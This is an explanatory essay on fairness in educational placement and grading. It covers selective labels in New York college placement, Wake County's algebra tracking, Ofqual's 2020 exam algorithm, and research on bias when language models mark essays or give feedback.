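*Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (2021), a US government review by the What Works Clearinghouse, rates an earlier report on the experiment as meeting the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations. The comparisons between groups deserve more caution than the overall results, because readers can't check which comparisons the researchers had planned before they saw the data. The trial's entry in a public registry, *Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students* (2021), dates from more than two years after the last placements, and its outcomes section says only "See paper".

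### The selective labels problem

The algorithm learned only from students whom the old rules had let into college-level courses, because nobody else had a first-attempt grade. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether that defendant would have returned.

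Suppose a college puts everyone with a test score of 60 or more into college-level English. Of 100 past students with a school average of 75, 20 scored at least 60, and 12 of those passed the course. The other 80 took the remedial course, so nobody knows how they would have done in the college-level one. An algorithm that used only school grades would learn from the 20 and predict a 60 per cent pass rate for all students with that average. If 24 of the other 80 would have passed, the true rate is only 36 per cent. Adding the test score to the algorithm helps only if scores relate to passing in the same way below 60 as above it.

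The problem is harder when people selected the students. If a teacher had picked those 20 students because they seemed determined, and nobody had recorded their determination, an algorithm could overestimate how well other students with the same grades and test scores would do.

Bergman and colleagues used the New York experiment to measure the problem. At one college, 99 per cent of students would have been placed in college-level English by at least one of the two systems, and 93 per cent in college-level maths. Random assignment therefore gave the researchers outcomes for a sample of almost every kind of student. They compared the predictions of two models, one built only on students whom the test would have admitted and one built without that restriction. In maths the predictions nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.94. In English the correlation was 0.22, and the restricted model's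 mean squared error was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the other model.

For a yes-or-no outcome, predicting a 50 per cent chance for every student produces an error of 0.25. The restricted English model did worse than that, and the unrestricted one did only slightly better. A college could easily miss this if it judged such a model by its fit to past records.

The researchers also used this college to measure bias, by comparing the placements of students who would have done equally well:

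bias = (gap in placement among students who would pass) × (share who would pass) + (gap among students who would not pass) × (share who would not).

Suppose 60 per cent of students would pass. If white students lead Black students by 20 points among those who would pass and by 10 points among those who would not, the bias is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

In maths, the researchers estimated that the test put Black students at least 15 points behind white students who were equally likely to pass. Hispanic students were at least 14 points behind white students, and women at least 13 points behind men. With the algorithm, Black students were still about 6 points behind, while the other two gaps fell to about 2 points and were not statistically significant. In English, the test put Black students 21 points behind and Hispanic students 13. The algorithm almost eliminated both gaps, apparently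 by sending nearly everyone at this college to the college-level course, which left little room for a gap.

The algorithm worked better for Hispanic students at this college than it did across the colleges combined. Each college had its own equations and cut-offs, so similar algorithms can narrow a gap at one college and widen it at another.

### The role of teachers' grades

The experiment compared an algorithm with a test, so it cannot show that algorithms place students more fairly than teachers do. It did find that high-school grades improved predictions of who would pass college-level courses. Among students in those courses, placement-test scores typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 per cent in maths. Adding high-school grades typically explained another 10 per cent of the variation in each subject. Those grades average many teachers'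 judgements over several years, so the algorithm was partly using teachers' knowledge to correct the test.

Averaging grades does not remove a bias that teachers share, such as a tendency to favour girls. The algorithm predicted whether students would earn a C or better, which also depended on an instructor's marking. If school teachers and college instructors favour the same group, an algorithm can pass on their bias while appearing accurate and fair. This is hard to rule out as a cause of women's large gain in maths. If inflated school grades had caused the gain, women's pass rates in college maths should have fallen. They did not, but generous college marking could have kept them up.

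Wake County in North Carolina offers a more direct comparison with teachers' judgement. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2015) studied its middle schools in *Early Math Coursework and College Readiness*. In 2010, the schools began using a prediction to decide who should join an accelerated maths track leading to algebra in eighth grade. Teachers, counsellors, parents and students traditionally make this choice. Under the new policy, a commercial model used each student's earlier test scores to predict their chance of passing the state algebra exam, and the district recommended the accelerated track for everyone with at least a 70 per cent chance. About three-quarters of students met that standard.

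Before the change, low-income students spent 8 per cent less of middle school on the accelerated track than schoolmates with the same predicted chance, and Black and Hispanic students spent 4 per cent less. In the latest cohorts, the income gap was a third of its former size and the racial gap was no longer significant. This result is partly built into the comparison, because schools that place students by predicted chance will give students with the same predicted chance the same placement, even if the prediction is biased. The result does show that schools had largely stopped treating such students differently. Raw gaps by race and income narrowed much less, because many low-income and minority students were below the cut-off.

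Schools did not always follow the rule. Among students close to the cut-off in the first two cohorts, qualifying raised the chance of acceleration by 26 percentage points for Black and Hispanic students. The increase for white and Asian students was only 10 points and was not statistically significant. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that white and Asian parents may have been more likely to ask for exceptions.

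Access also had drawbacks. Students who entered the accelerated track because they narrowly met the cut-off were about 40 percentage points less likely to earn an A or B in maths that year, and their test scores did not clearly change. They were over 30 percentage points more likely to take and pass geometry in ninth grade, but most accelerated students had left the track by then.

### Better predictions or more places

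Later research casts doubt on whether the algorithm's better predictions explain the gains of students in New York. In *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill (2024) combined the New York data with a second experiment at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and followed the 29,999 students for nine semesters. At those five colleges, students could enter a college-level course by meeting the standard on any one of several measures, such as high-school grades, instead of being placed by a weighted equation, and nobody could move down.

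Students who moved up because of the new systems were about 8 percentage points more likely to complete a first college-level course in the subject than similar students who stayed under the test rule, and they earned almost two more credits. They were also 1.5 points more likely to gain a qualification or transfer to a four-year college, though this difference was not significant. At the five new colleges alone, students who moved up were 15 points more likely to complete the first English course and 10 points more likely to complete the first maths course, but their total credits did not rise significantly.

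In New York, the algorithm also moved some students down to remedial courses because it predicted a low chance of passing. In English, these students became 7 percentage points less likely to complete the college-level course and 5 points less likely to gain a qualification or transfer. The effects in maths were also negative but not significant. Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that students gained from greater access to college-level courses, not from more accurate sorting. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, reached the same conclusion using data from the New York colleges.

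The algorithm could predict well and still harm these students because it predicted whether they would pass the college-level course, not whether taking a remedial course first would improve their chances. Suppose a student has a 40 per cent chance of passing college-level English if she goes straight into it. A remedial course would raise that to 50 per cent, but only 60 per cent of students like her go on from the remedial course to the college-level one. Her overall chance by that route is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. An algorithm with a cut-off of 45 per cent would send her to the remedial course and so lower her chance of passing from 40 to 30 per cent. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only 6 per cent of students in English and 10 per cent in maths would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course.

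The combined study is only partly a replication, because seven of its twelve colleges were in the original experiment and the same research centre ran both. Across all 29,999 students, the new systems had no significant effect on any main outcome. The old and new systems placed most students at the same level, and in New York the harm to students who moved down offset some of the benefit to others. Black and low-income students made up a slightly larger share of those who could move up than of the whole sample, so the policy has some potential to narrow gaps. Litschwartz and colleagues found no differences in benefit by race, gender or income, but they could have detected only large differences, of at least 6 to 15 percentage points in completion rates.

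### Cut-offs as human choices

A critic could argue, with much justification, that these rules only moved human judgement earlier, to the choice of inputs and cut-offs. Florida chose a lower IQ bar for disadvantaged children, and many of the children found by screening would not have qualified without it. Wake County chose a cut-off of 70 per cent. In New York, college staff decided that success meant a C, and faculty chose to protect pass rates rather than maximise the number of passes.

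A cut-off can also change the gap between groups even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose two groups of 100 students have these predicted chances of passing:

| Predicted chance | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 40 | 20 |
| 45% to 59% | 40 | 50 |
| Below 45% | 20 | 30 |

With a cut-off of 60 per cent, the college places 40 students from Group A and 20 from Group B in the harder course. With a cut-off of 45 per cent, it places 80 from Group A and 70 from Group B, so the gap falls from 20 students to 10.

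But faculty set a cut-off before they know which students it will affect, so they cannot be harsher on a particular student because of her name or accent. They can also see the likely consequences in advance, which a teacher making one referral at a time cannot. The New York colleges used only part of this advantage. Their sample spreadsheet had columns for placement and pass rates but none for race or gender, so faculty could not have learned from it that Hispanic students might gain less in maths. In Wake County, outsiders could not inspect the prediction because the company that supplied it did not publish the model.

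NWEA's *States should support student access to advanced math courses* argues that automatic enrolment gives students fairer access than relying on teachers' recommendations or requiring families to express interest. NWEA sells school tests, so it has a commercial interest in such rules, but the evidence from Florida and Wake County also supports its argument. Automatic enrolment can only help if a school offers the course. NWEA's *Unequal access to eighth-grade algebra* found that rural schools, high-poverty schools and schools where more than three-quarters of students are Black or Latino were less likely to offer algebra in eighth grade.

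## England's 2020 exam grades: an algorithm applied to teachers' judgements

In the summer of 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, collected teachers' judgements of their own students and adjusted them with an algorithm. In the placement cases, by contrast, a test or formula replaced either teachers' decisions or another test.

The government had cancelled that summer's exams in March because of covid-19. These were mainly GCSEs, taken at 16, and A levels, taken at 18 and used to decide many university places. According to an MP quoted in *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), part of Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Ofqual's chair later said that Ofqual had first preferred socially distanced exams. Ministers instead told Ofqual to arrange grades without exams and to keep their distribution similar to previous years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards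 and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out how it did this.

Schools submitted two judgements for every student in every subject: the grade the student would most likely have got in the exam, officially called a "centre assessment grade" or CAG, and the student's rank among everyone taking that subject at the school. At least two teachers signed off each set of grades, and schools were not allowed to tell students what they had submitted.

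Ofqual expected teachers' rank orders to be more reliable than their grades. In earlier research, teachers had overestimated about a third of grades and underestimated about a sixth, but their estimates correlated with the real results at between 0.76 and 0.85. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every student can still rank them correctly. The 2020 grades were generous. If exam boards had awarded them unchanged, 37.7 per cent of A-level grades would have been A or A*, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

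### From a school's history to a student's grade

Suppose ten students are taking A-level history at a school where ten students took it in each of the previous three years. Of those 30 earlier students, three got an A, nine a B, twelve a C and six a D. So 10 per cent got an A or above, 40 per cent a B or above and 80 per cent a C or above.

The exam boards started from this record and adjusted it if the new students had stronger or weaker GCSE results than the earlier ones. National data showed how students with a given level of GCSE results usually did in each A level. The boards used this pattern to work out expected results for both groups, and then calculated for each grade:

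predicted share = school's past share + r × (share expected for this year's students − share expected for past students).

Here r is the proportion of students whose GCSE results the boards could trace, using the lower of the two groups' figures. If r is 0.9 and the expected share at B or above is 50 per cent for this year's students and 40 per cent for the earlier ones, the prediction rises from 40 to 49 per cent, enough for one more B. If the two groups have similar GCSE results, the prediction stays at 40 per cent.

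In that simpler case, the class gets one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds. The boards then handed out these grades in rank order:

| Rank | Teacher's grade | Algorithm's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | B | C |
| 6 | B | C |
| 7 | C | C |
| 8 | C | C |
| 9 | C | D |
| 10 | D | D |

Finally, the boards adjusted the grade boundaries to bring national results into line with national predictions. To do this, they gave each student an artificial mark by spreading the students in each grade over a range of 100 marks. The three students with Bs in this example would get 483, 450 and 417, with the boundary for an A at 500. If the boards then lowered that boundary to 480 across the country, the student ranked second, with 483, would get an A.

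Without such a shift, the algorithm lowers six of the ten grades. The teacher's grades for this class don't affect any of the results. The student ranked first loses her A* because nobody at the school had got one in the previous three years. Outstanding GCSE results would help her only by slightly raising the prediction for the whole class.

### What the algorithm could and could not correct

Suppose another school has the same history and equally strong students, but its teachers are more cautious and predict one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds. If universities saw only the teachers' grades, the cautious school's students would lose out to the generous school's. The algorithm instead gives both classes the same set of grades. If generous schools mostly taught one ethnic group and cautious schools another, the algorithm would also remove a bias between the groups.

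The algorithm cannot correct bias within a class. Suppose that Leila deserves fourth place in the invented class and Tom fifth, but the teacher underrates girls and swaps them. The class still has one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds, so comparing it with the school's history would not reveal the mistake. The algorithm also makes the mistake more harmful. The teacher predicted a B for both students, so the swap would not have affected their grades if those predictions had stood. Under the algorithm, Tom gets a B and Leila a C.

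Ofqual knew that rank orders might be biased. It gave teachers guidance on avoiding unconscious bias. It also consulted on whether to adjust results statistically by sex, ethnicity or socio-economic status so that gaps between groups matched those of earlier years. It proposed making no adjustment, and 64 per cent of respondents agreed. Ofqual argued that it could not tell which schools had submitted biased rankings or how biased those rankings were. Any adjustment would also have moved some students above others because of their sex or ethnicity, including in classes where the teacher had ranked everyone fairly.

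### Lowered grades and small classes

The algorithm lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most changes were by a single grade, but about 25,000 of the 718,276 grades fell by two or more. Results were still better than in 2019, with 27.6 per cent of grades at A or above.

Part of the improvement came from a special rule for small classes, where a few past results are a poor guide. Ofqual measured the size of a class by the harmonic mean of its current and past numbers:

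combined size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ current students + 0.5 ÷ past students).

If the combined size was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the prediction, and above 15 they used the prediction alone. The invented class, with 10 current and 30 past students, has a combined size of exactly 15, so the teacher's grades have no weight. A class with 4 current and 12 past students has a combined size of 6, so the teacher's grades have 90 per cent of the weight.

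Because teachers' grades were generous, this rule favoured subjects that few students take. The share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and 0.5 points above it in psychology, where 8 per cent did. Ofqual could have offset the extra high grades by marking larger classes down further, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them.

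Small classes are more common in fee-charging independent schools. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, to 48.6 per cent. The share rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives and by only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes. The rule probably explains much of the difference, although these figures don't isolate its effect.

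### The reversal

Scotland had used a similar process and published its results on 4 August. It had lowered 124,564 results by one grade, and critics said this hurt poorer students. A week later it restored the teachers' grades wherever they were higher. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) describes what followed in England. On the day of Scotland's reversal, the Education Secretary promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. A-level students received the algorithm's grades on 13 August. Many were angry, and some demonstrated in London. On 17 August Ofqual announced that everyone would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. GCSE students received their results on the same basis three days later.

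All ten students in the invented class would now get the grades their teacher gave them, including Leila's B. But students at the cautious school would keep their lower grades, because the reversal also restored the differences in how generously schools graded.

Politicians had warned about bias before the results came out. The Education Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Getting the grades they’ve earned* (2020) in July, and its chair, Robert Halfon, wrote in PoliticsHome's *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* (2020) that the system risked inaccuracy and bias against disadvantaged young people. In November the Education Committee (2020) published his accusation that Ofqual had "ignored repeated warnings". Ofqual maintained in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) that students from poorer families had been treated fairly.

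### What happened to the gaps

Lee and his co-authors at Ofqual compared the results each system produced, or would have produced, with earlier exam results. They used about 471,000 A-level grades from 2020, in 30 subjects, not including maths. The gaps below are in percentage points, and deprivation refers to family incomes in the student's neighbourhood.

| | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades | Algorithm | Final grades |
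|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade A or above** | | | | |
| Girls' lead over boys | 2.1 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| White students' lead over Black students | 8.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Lead of students not eligible for free school meals | 6.1 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Least deprived third's lead over most deprived third | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| **Grade C or above** | | | | |
| Girls' lead over boys | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
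| White students' lead over Black students | 7.6 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Lead of students not eligible for free school meals | 6.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Least deprived third's lead over most deprived third | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

The algorithm kept the ethnic and deprivation gaps fairly close to those of 2019, while teachers' grades widened them at grade A and narrowed them at grade C. Teachers raised results for every group, and groups that already did well had few students below a C but many within reach of an A, so the pattern need not mean that teachers were biased in opposite directions at the two grades. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* similarly found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results, which had more room to improve.

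As in Florida, the result depends on the choice of measure. Under teachers' grades, white students' lead over Black students at grade A or above grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio. White students were 1.5 times as likely as Black students to get an A or A* in 2019, and about 1.4 times as likely under teachers' grades. Measured by average grade, no gap in the table changed by more than 0.07 of a grade under any of the systems.

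Whether the algorithm hurt poorer students depends on what its grades are compared with. Compared with teachers' grades, it cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points in the most deprived third and 8.3 in the least deprived third. At grade A, the cut was smaller in the most deprived third (10.4 points) than in the least deprived (11.4). Compared with the 2019 exams, the most deprived third did slightly better under the algorithm, and its gap with the least deprived third narrowed at both grades. Students who knew their teachers had predicted a B compared their grade with that B, while Ofqual compared the algorithm's grades with earlier years' results.

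Girls' lead over boys in average grade rose from 0.15 of a grade in 2019 to 0.20 in 2020, under both the teachers' grades and the algorithm. In earlier years, boys had done slightly better at A level than girls with similar GCSE results and backgrounds, but that advantage disappeared under every version of the 2020 grades. Lee and colleagues think girls' attainment had probably improved, because GCSE grades showed no equivalent change. But teachers who ranked girls too high would have produced the same pattern, and Lavy found that Israeli teachers favoured girls when marking their own students. The algorithm would have passed on such a bias because it kept each school's rank order. Girls' lead had also been growing under exams, from 1.3 points at grade A in 2018 to 2.1 in 2019, so the data can't show whether teacher bias contributed to the 2020 rise.

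Nobody sat the 2020 exams, so this analysis can show whether gaps changed but not whether individual students got the grades they deserved. It also lacks ethnicity and deprivation data for about 44 per cent of grades at independent schools, so it is a weak test of whether the small-class rule favoured richer students.

### Teachers' grades without an algorithm in 2021

The government cancelled exams again in 2021. This time teachers graded students on what they had been taught, and no algorithm adjusted the results. Nearly 45 per cent of A-level grades in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were A or A*, according to TeachingTimes' *Summer 2021 Results Analysis and Quality Assurance* (2021).

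Lee (2021), in *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis*, compared students with similar earlier results and backgrounds to find gaps between groups that had changed by more than normal yearly variation. Most gaps had not changed notably since 2019. At A level, no ethnic group or level of deprivation showed a notable change on all three measures (average grade, chance of reaching an A and chance of reaching a C). Boys' grades fell relative to those of similar girls, by no more than 0.2 of a grade. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2021* (2021) reports that Ofqual found a shift of 4.4 percentage points towards girls at grade A between 2019 and 2021. At GCSE, students eligible for free school meals and Gypsy and Roma students lost up to 0.18 of a grade relative to similar students.

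TeachingTimes reported that the gap between private and state schools was the widest in the modern era. Lee's comparison of similar students found a more modest change, with independent schools gaining 0.11 of an A-level grade on academies, a common type of state school. None of these changes can be attributed to teachers' marking alone, because some students had missed far more teaching than others during the pandemic. Lee concludes that the effects of lost learning cannot be separated from those of the new grading.

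### The case for and against the algorithm

The best argument for the algorithm is that the realistic alternative was unadjusted teachers' grades, not exams. Those grades favour students from generous schools over students from cautious schools who compete for the same university places. Ofqual tested the algorithm on the 2019 results, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the algorithm predicted more than 90 per cent of grades to within one grade, and Ofqual considered its accuracy comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. The algorithm also mostly kept grade gaps by ethnicity and deprivation close to those that exams had produced.

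The accuracy test assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, so its figures leave out the errors and biases in teachers' real rankings. A result within one grade can also still mean that a student who needs an A for a university place gets a B.

Stable gaps also don't show that the grades were fair. The algorithm carried each school's past results forward, so Ofqual expected it to preserve the link between a school's results and the make-up of its students. If students at a poor school had done badly in earlier years because of weak teaching, the algorithm would predict similar results for their successors. An exam would have given an exceptional student there a chance to do better. Under the algorithm, her grade depended on how earlier students had done, and neither she nor her teachers could change it by producing better work. Students in very small classes, which were more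 common at independent schools, faced no such limit.

The same objection applies to schools that were improving. Released emails collected by Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021) include a warning that the method would penalise these schools and build inequality into the system. Ofqual had considered allowing for trends, but found that only 0.8 per cent of schools had beaten the national average change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. For most schools, a forecast of further improvement would therefore have been a guess. But students at the few schools that were improving had no way to show it before results day.

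## Language models as markers and writing coaches

Unlike Ofqual's 2020 algorithm, a language model can read a student's essay, so it could recognise an exceptional student at a school with poor past results, or show that a teacher has marked an essay too harshly. But it can also be influenced by features of the writing associated with a student's background, and by anything a teacher tells it about the student.

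### AI as a second judge of writing

Some of the best evidence for using AI to check teachers comes from No More Marking, a British organisation that runs writing assessments for schools. It first asked a language model to mark each piece of writing. Its paper *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that the model disagreed with groups of teachers in a significant minority of cases, sometimes bafflingly. The organisation then switched to comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces and decides which is better. Software combines thousands of these decisions to give each piece a score, from about 300 to 700, based on which others it beat.

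The first trial covered 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81 per cent of 3,640 decisions by teachers. In the previous assessment of that age group, teachers had agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time. A later assessment covered about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 schools. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with 83 per cent of 133,983 human decisions. Half of the disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart on the scale, and only 324 were over pieces more than 80 points apart.

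When staff reviewed the largest disagreements, they concluded that the teachers had made the mistakes. Some had clicked the wrong button and others had been put off by untidy handwriting. One teacher reviewed her decision and accepted that handwriting had swayed her. The AI is less likely to be swayed by handwriting because it transcribes each script before judging it.

Handwriting can also suggest a writer's gender. No More Marking quotes a 2018 Ofqual study in which an examiner said the writer of an exam script was "definitely a boy", and the examiners' comments mentioned scruffy writing. A typed transcript removes this cue even if AI does none of the judging. No More Marking now lets teachers read the AI's transcript when they make their own comparisons.

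No More Marking sells this service, and its own staff decided which disagreements were human errors. Its figures also give a single agreement rate for all pupils, with no breakdown by gender, ethnicity or first language. A high overall rate does not show that a judge is fair. Suppose teachers compare 1,000 pairs of essays, each with one by a girl and an equally good one by a boy, and choose the girl's essay 500 times. An AI judge that agrees with 83 per cent of their decisions reverses the other 170. If it reverses 85 in each direction, it also chooses the girl's essay 500 times. But if it switches 150 decisions from the boy's essay to the girl's and only 20 the other way, it chooses the girl's essay 630 times, with the same agreement rate.

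An AI judge that copied the teachers' own bias would agree with them even more often. Reviewing only the largest disagreements would rarely expose a small, steady penalty against one group. Christodoulou and Wheadon, the organisation's director of education and its chief executive, accept in *The black box of AI assessment* that they still have work to do on unusual responses, attempts to trick the AI and the AI's effects on teaching. They recommend that teachers make 10 per cent of the judgements, which is enough for teachers to see every piece twice.

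### GPT-4o's marks by ethnicity

In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, researchers at the American testing organisation ETS, compared the marks that AI and humans gave to students of different ethnicities. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Expert markers had already scored the essays from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o used the same scoring guide. Neither the markers nor the model was told the students' ethnicity.

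GPT-4o gave lower marks than the human markers, averaging 2.8 against their 3.7, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. The average fell by about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students. For Asian American students it fell by about 1.1, from 4.3 to 3.2, but was still the highest, so the gap between them and other students narrowed. The researchers thought the larger drop looked unfair but could not explain it.

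One possible cause is that GPT-4o rarely gave high marks. It gave a 6 to only three essays, while human markers gave a 6 to 732. Asian American students scored 0.6 above the overall average under human marking and 0.4 above it under GPT-4o. A model that shrank every essay's distance from the average by a third would produce exactly this change, even if ethnicity and anything associated with it did not affect its marks. But such shrinkage would also have lowered white, Black and Hispanic students' marks by different amounts, unless their average human marks were nearly the same, so it may be only part of the explanation.

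Older marking programs sometimes favoured Asian students instead. On an English test, ETS's e-rater program tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human markers did, perhaps because it rewarded memorised, off-topic paragraphs. An experimental program from a 2021 coding competition also marked Asian Americans more generously than people did. The direction of the difference depends on the program, so we can learn little about one program by auditing another.

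### Middling marks from newer models

Newer models also avoid extreme marks. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. On average, all three models gave several points less than human examiners to essays the examiners had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, says the test used the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT available in April.

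Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker, because very high and very low human marks are partly due to luck. But luck would not narrow the range of marks a second marker gave, and the models' marks had only 47 to 82 per cent of the human marks' spread, depending on the model and university. The researchers tried 27 combinations of instructions for each model, including some that described how marks are usually distributed, but none removed the problem.

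A model that uses a narrower range of marks than human examiners can make a disparity look smaller without treating anyone more fairly. Suppose examiners give two groups average marks of 66 and 58, and a model shrinks all differences to 60 per cent of their size. The gap between the groups falls from 8 marks to 4.8. A university that checked only the gap might think the model had reduced bias, when it was just worse than the examiners at distinguishing strong essays from weak ones.

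Checking one model's marks against another's is unlikely to reveal a bias that both share. At least two of the three models put the essay in the same degree class in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the models' combined class matched the human markers' class for only 63 per cent of essays at Cambridge, 53 per cent at Nottingham and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise warns that AI marking may affect some groups of students more than others, but it gives no results by ethnicity, gender or first language.

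### Informal and non-native English

The models in the OpRaise test also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary. These features had almost no relation to the human marks. A student who argues well in plain English could therefore lose marks, and this may happen more often to students writing in a second language.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects marks. They wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard academic English, then rewrote each answer in informal language, with non-native phrasing and with grammar errors, while trying to keep its content the same. Two open models from 2024 marked every version out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

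| Average marks lost on essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties are statistically significant. In maths and programming, the only significant penalty was 0.4 marks for non-native phrasing in maths. A model can check whether x = 4 however the student explains it, but it has no such check for the quality of an argument. Quinn's experiment with teachers fits this explanation, because the racial gap was larger when the criterion was vague.

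Slang can make an argument less precise, so some of the penalty may reflect a real loss of content. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and real students' writing may differ. No teachers marked the rewritten versions, so the test can't show whether the models were harsher than teachers would have been. It does show that a school can't assume a model will ignore style just because it is told to.

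*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested an open model that its developers had adapted for marking. The test used 12,100 real essays from TOEFL, an English test, by second-language writers with 11 different first languages. The model's scores were systematically too high or too low depending on the writer's first language, even among writers in the same proficiency band. However, there were only three bands, so writers within one band could still differ considerably in ability.

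Language models may learn to prefer standard English partly through reward models, which developers use during training to score possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models predicted human preferences less accurately for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Neither study tested marking, but a model with this preference could penalise Black students even without information about their race. Schools often require standard English in essays, so whether such a penalty counts as bias depends partly on whether the task was to use standard English or to make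 an argument.

### What a model can infer from an essay

A model may also infer a student's demographics from an essay. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* tested GPT-4o on 5,592 American school essays covering six topics. In separate sessions, the model guessed each student's gender, guessed whether English was the student's first language, and scored the essay.

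GPT-4o usually declined to guess the writer's gender. It guessed for only about 8 per cent of essays, and was right about 92 per cent of the time. It guessed first language for nearly every essay, and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Always answering "native" would have been right more often, because native speakers wrote about 90 per cent of the essays. The best evidence of real skill comes from the topic with the most non-native writers, where they wrote 25 per cent of the essays and GPT-4o was right 86 per cent of the time.

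Scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when GPT-4o had correctly identified them as non-native. The paper does not make clear whether these students' scores were too high or too low. The effect seems modest, since first language explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scoring errors among students whose background the model had identified correctly.

Some essays probably had stronger signs of a second language, which made the guess easier and the scoring less accurate. The guess did not cause the scoring errors, because the model scored the essays in a separate session. A model can therefore treat non-native writers differently without classifying them as non-native.

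AI marks show less evidence of gender bias. Most of the gender tests in the GPT-4o study were not significant, and *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no gender bias in programs that scored French language tests. These results differ from the consistent bias that Lavy found in Israeli teachers' marks, but they do not show whether other models have a gender bias.

### Feedback that changes with the student's stated identity

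A teacher may describe a student to a model to get more personal feedback. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives an example in which a GPT model scored the same third-grade essay higher when the instructions described the student as White rather than Black. A single essay can't show how often this happens.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) studied written comments on a larger scale. The researchers asked each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to act as an English teacher and comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. The researchers then repeated the request for the same essays with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

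To find these changes, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in the two sets of feedback and calculated:

z = log(odds of the word in one set ÷ odds of the word in the other) ÷ standard error.

Suppose "great" accounts for 300 of 100,000 words in feedback for students described as Black and 200 of 100,000 for those described as White. The ratio of the odds is about 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41. Dividing that by the standard error, 0.09, gives a z of about 4.5. The researchers adjusted the counts so that rare words would not dominate, and kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. They then looked for words that met this standard in more than one model, to guard against chance results, and read examples to see how the models had used them.

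| Stated identity | Words that became more common | Words that became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | great, excellent, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic, compared with White | formal, English, vocabulary, family, cultural | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian, compared with White | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, counterargument, confusing |
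| Female, compared with male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel, respectful | specific, explain, claim, data |

When the instructions described a student as Black, the models praised personal experience more and sometimes suggested that the student write about leadership or systemic problems. They gave Hispanic students more advice about formal English, although the essays contained the same mistakes. GPT-4o told a student described as Asian that capitalising "I" would show self-respect. White students received more comments on evidence and the structure of their argument. The models addressed girls in warmer and more personal language, such as "I love your confidence".

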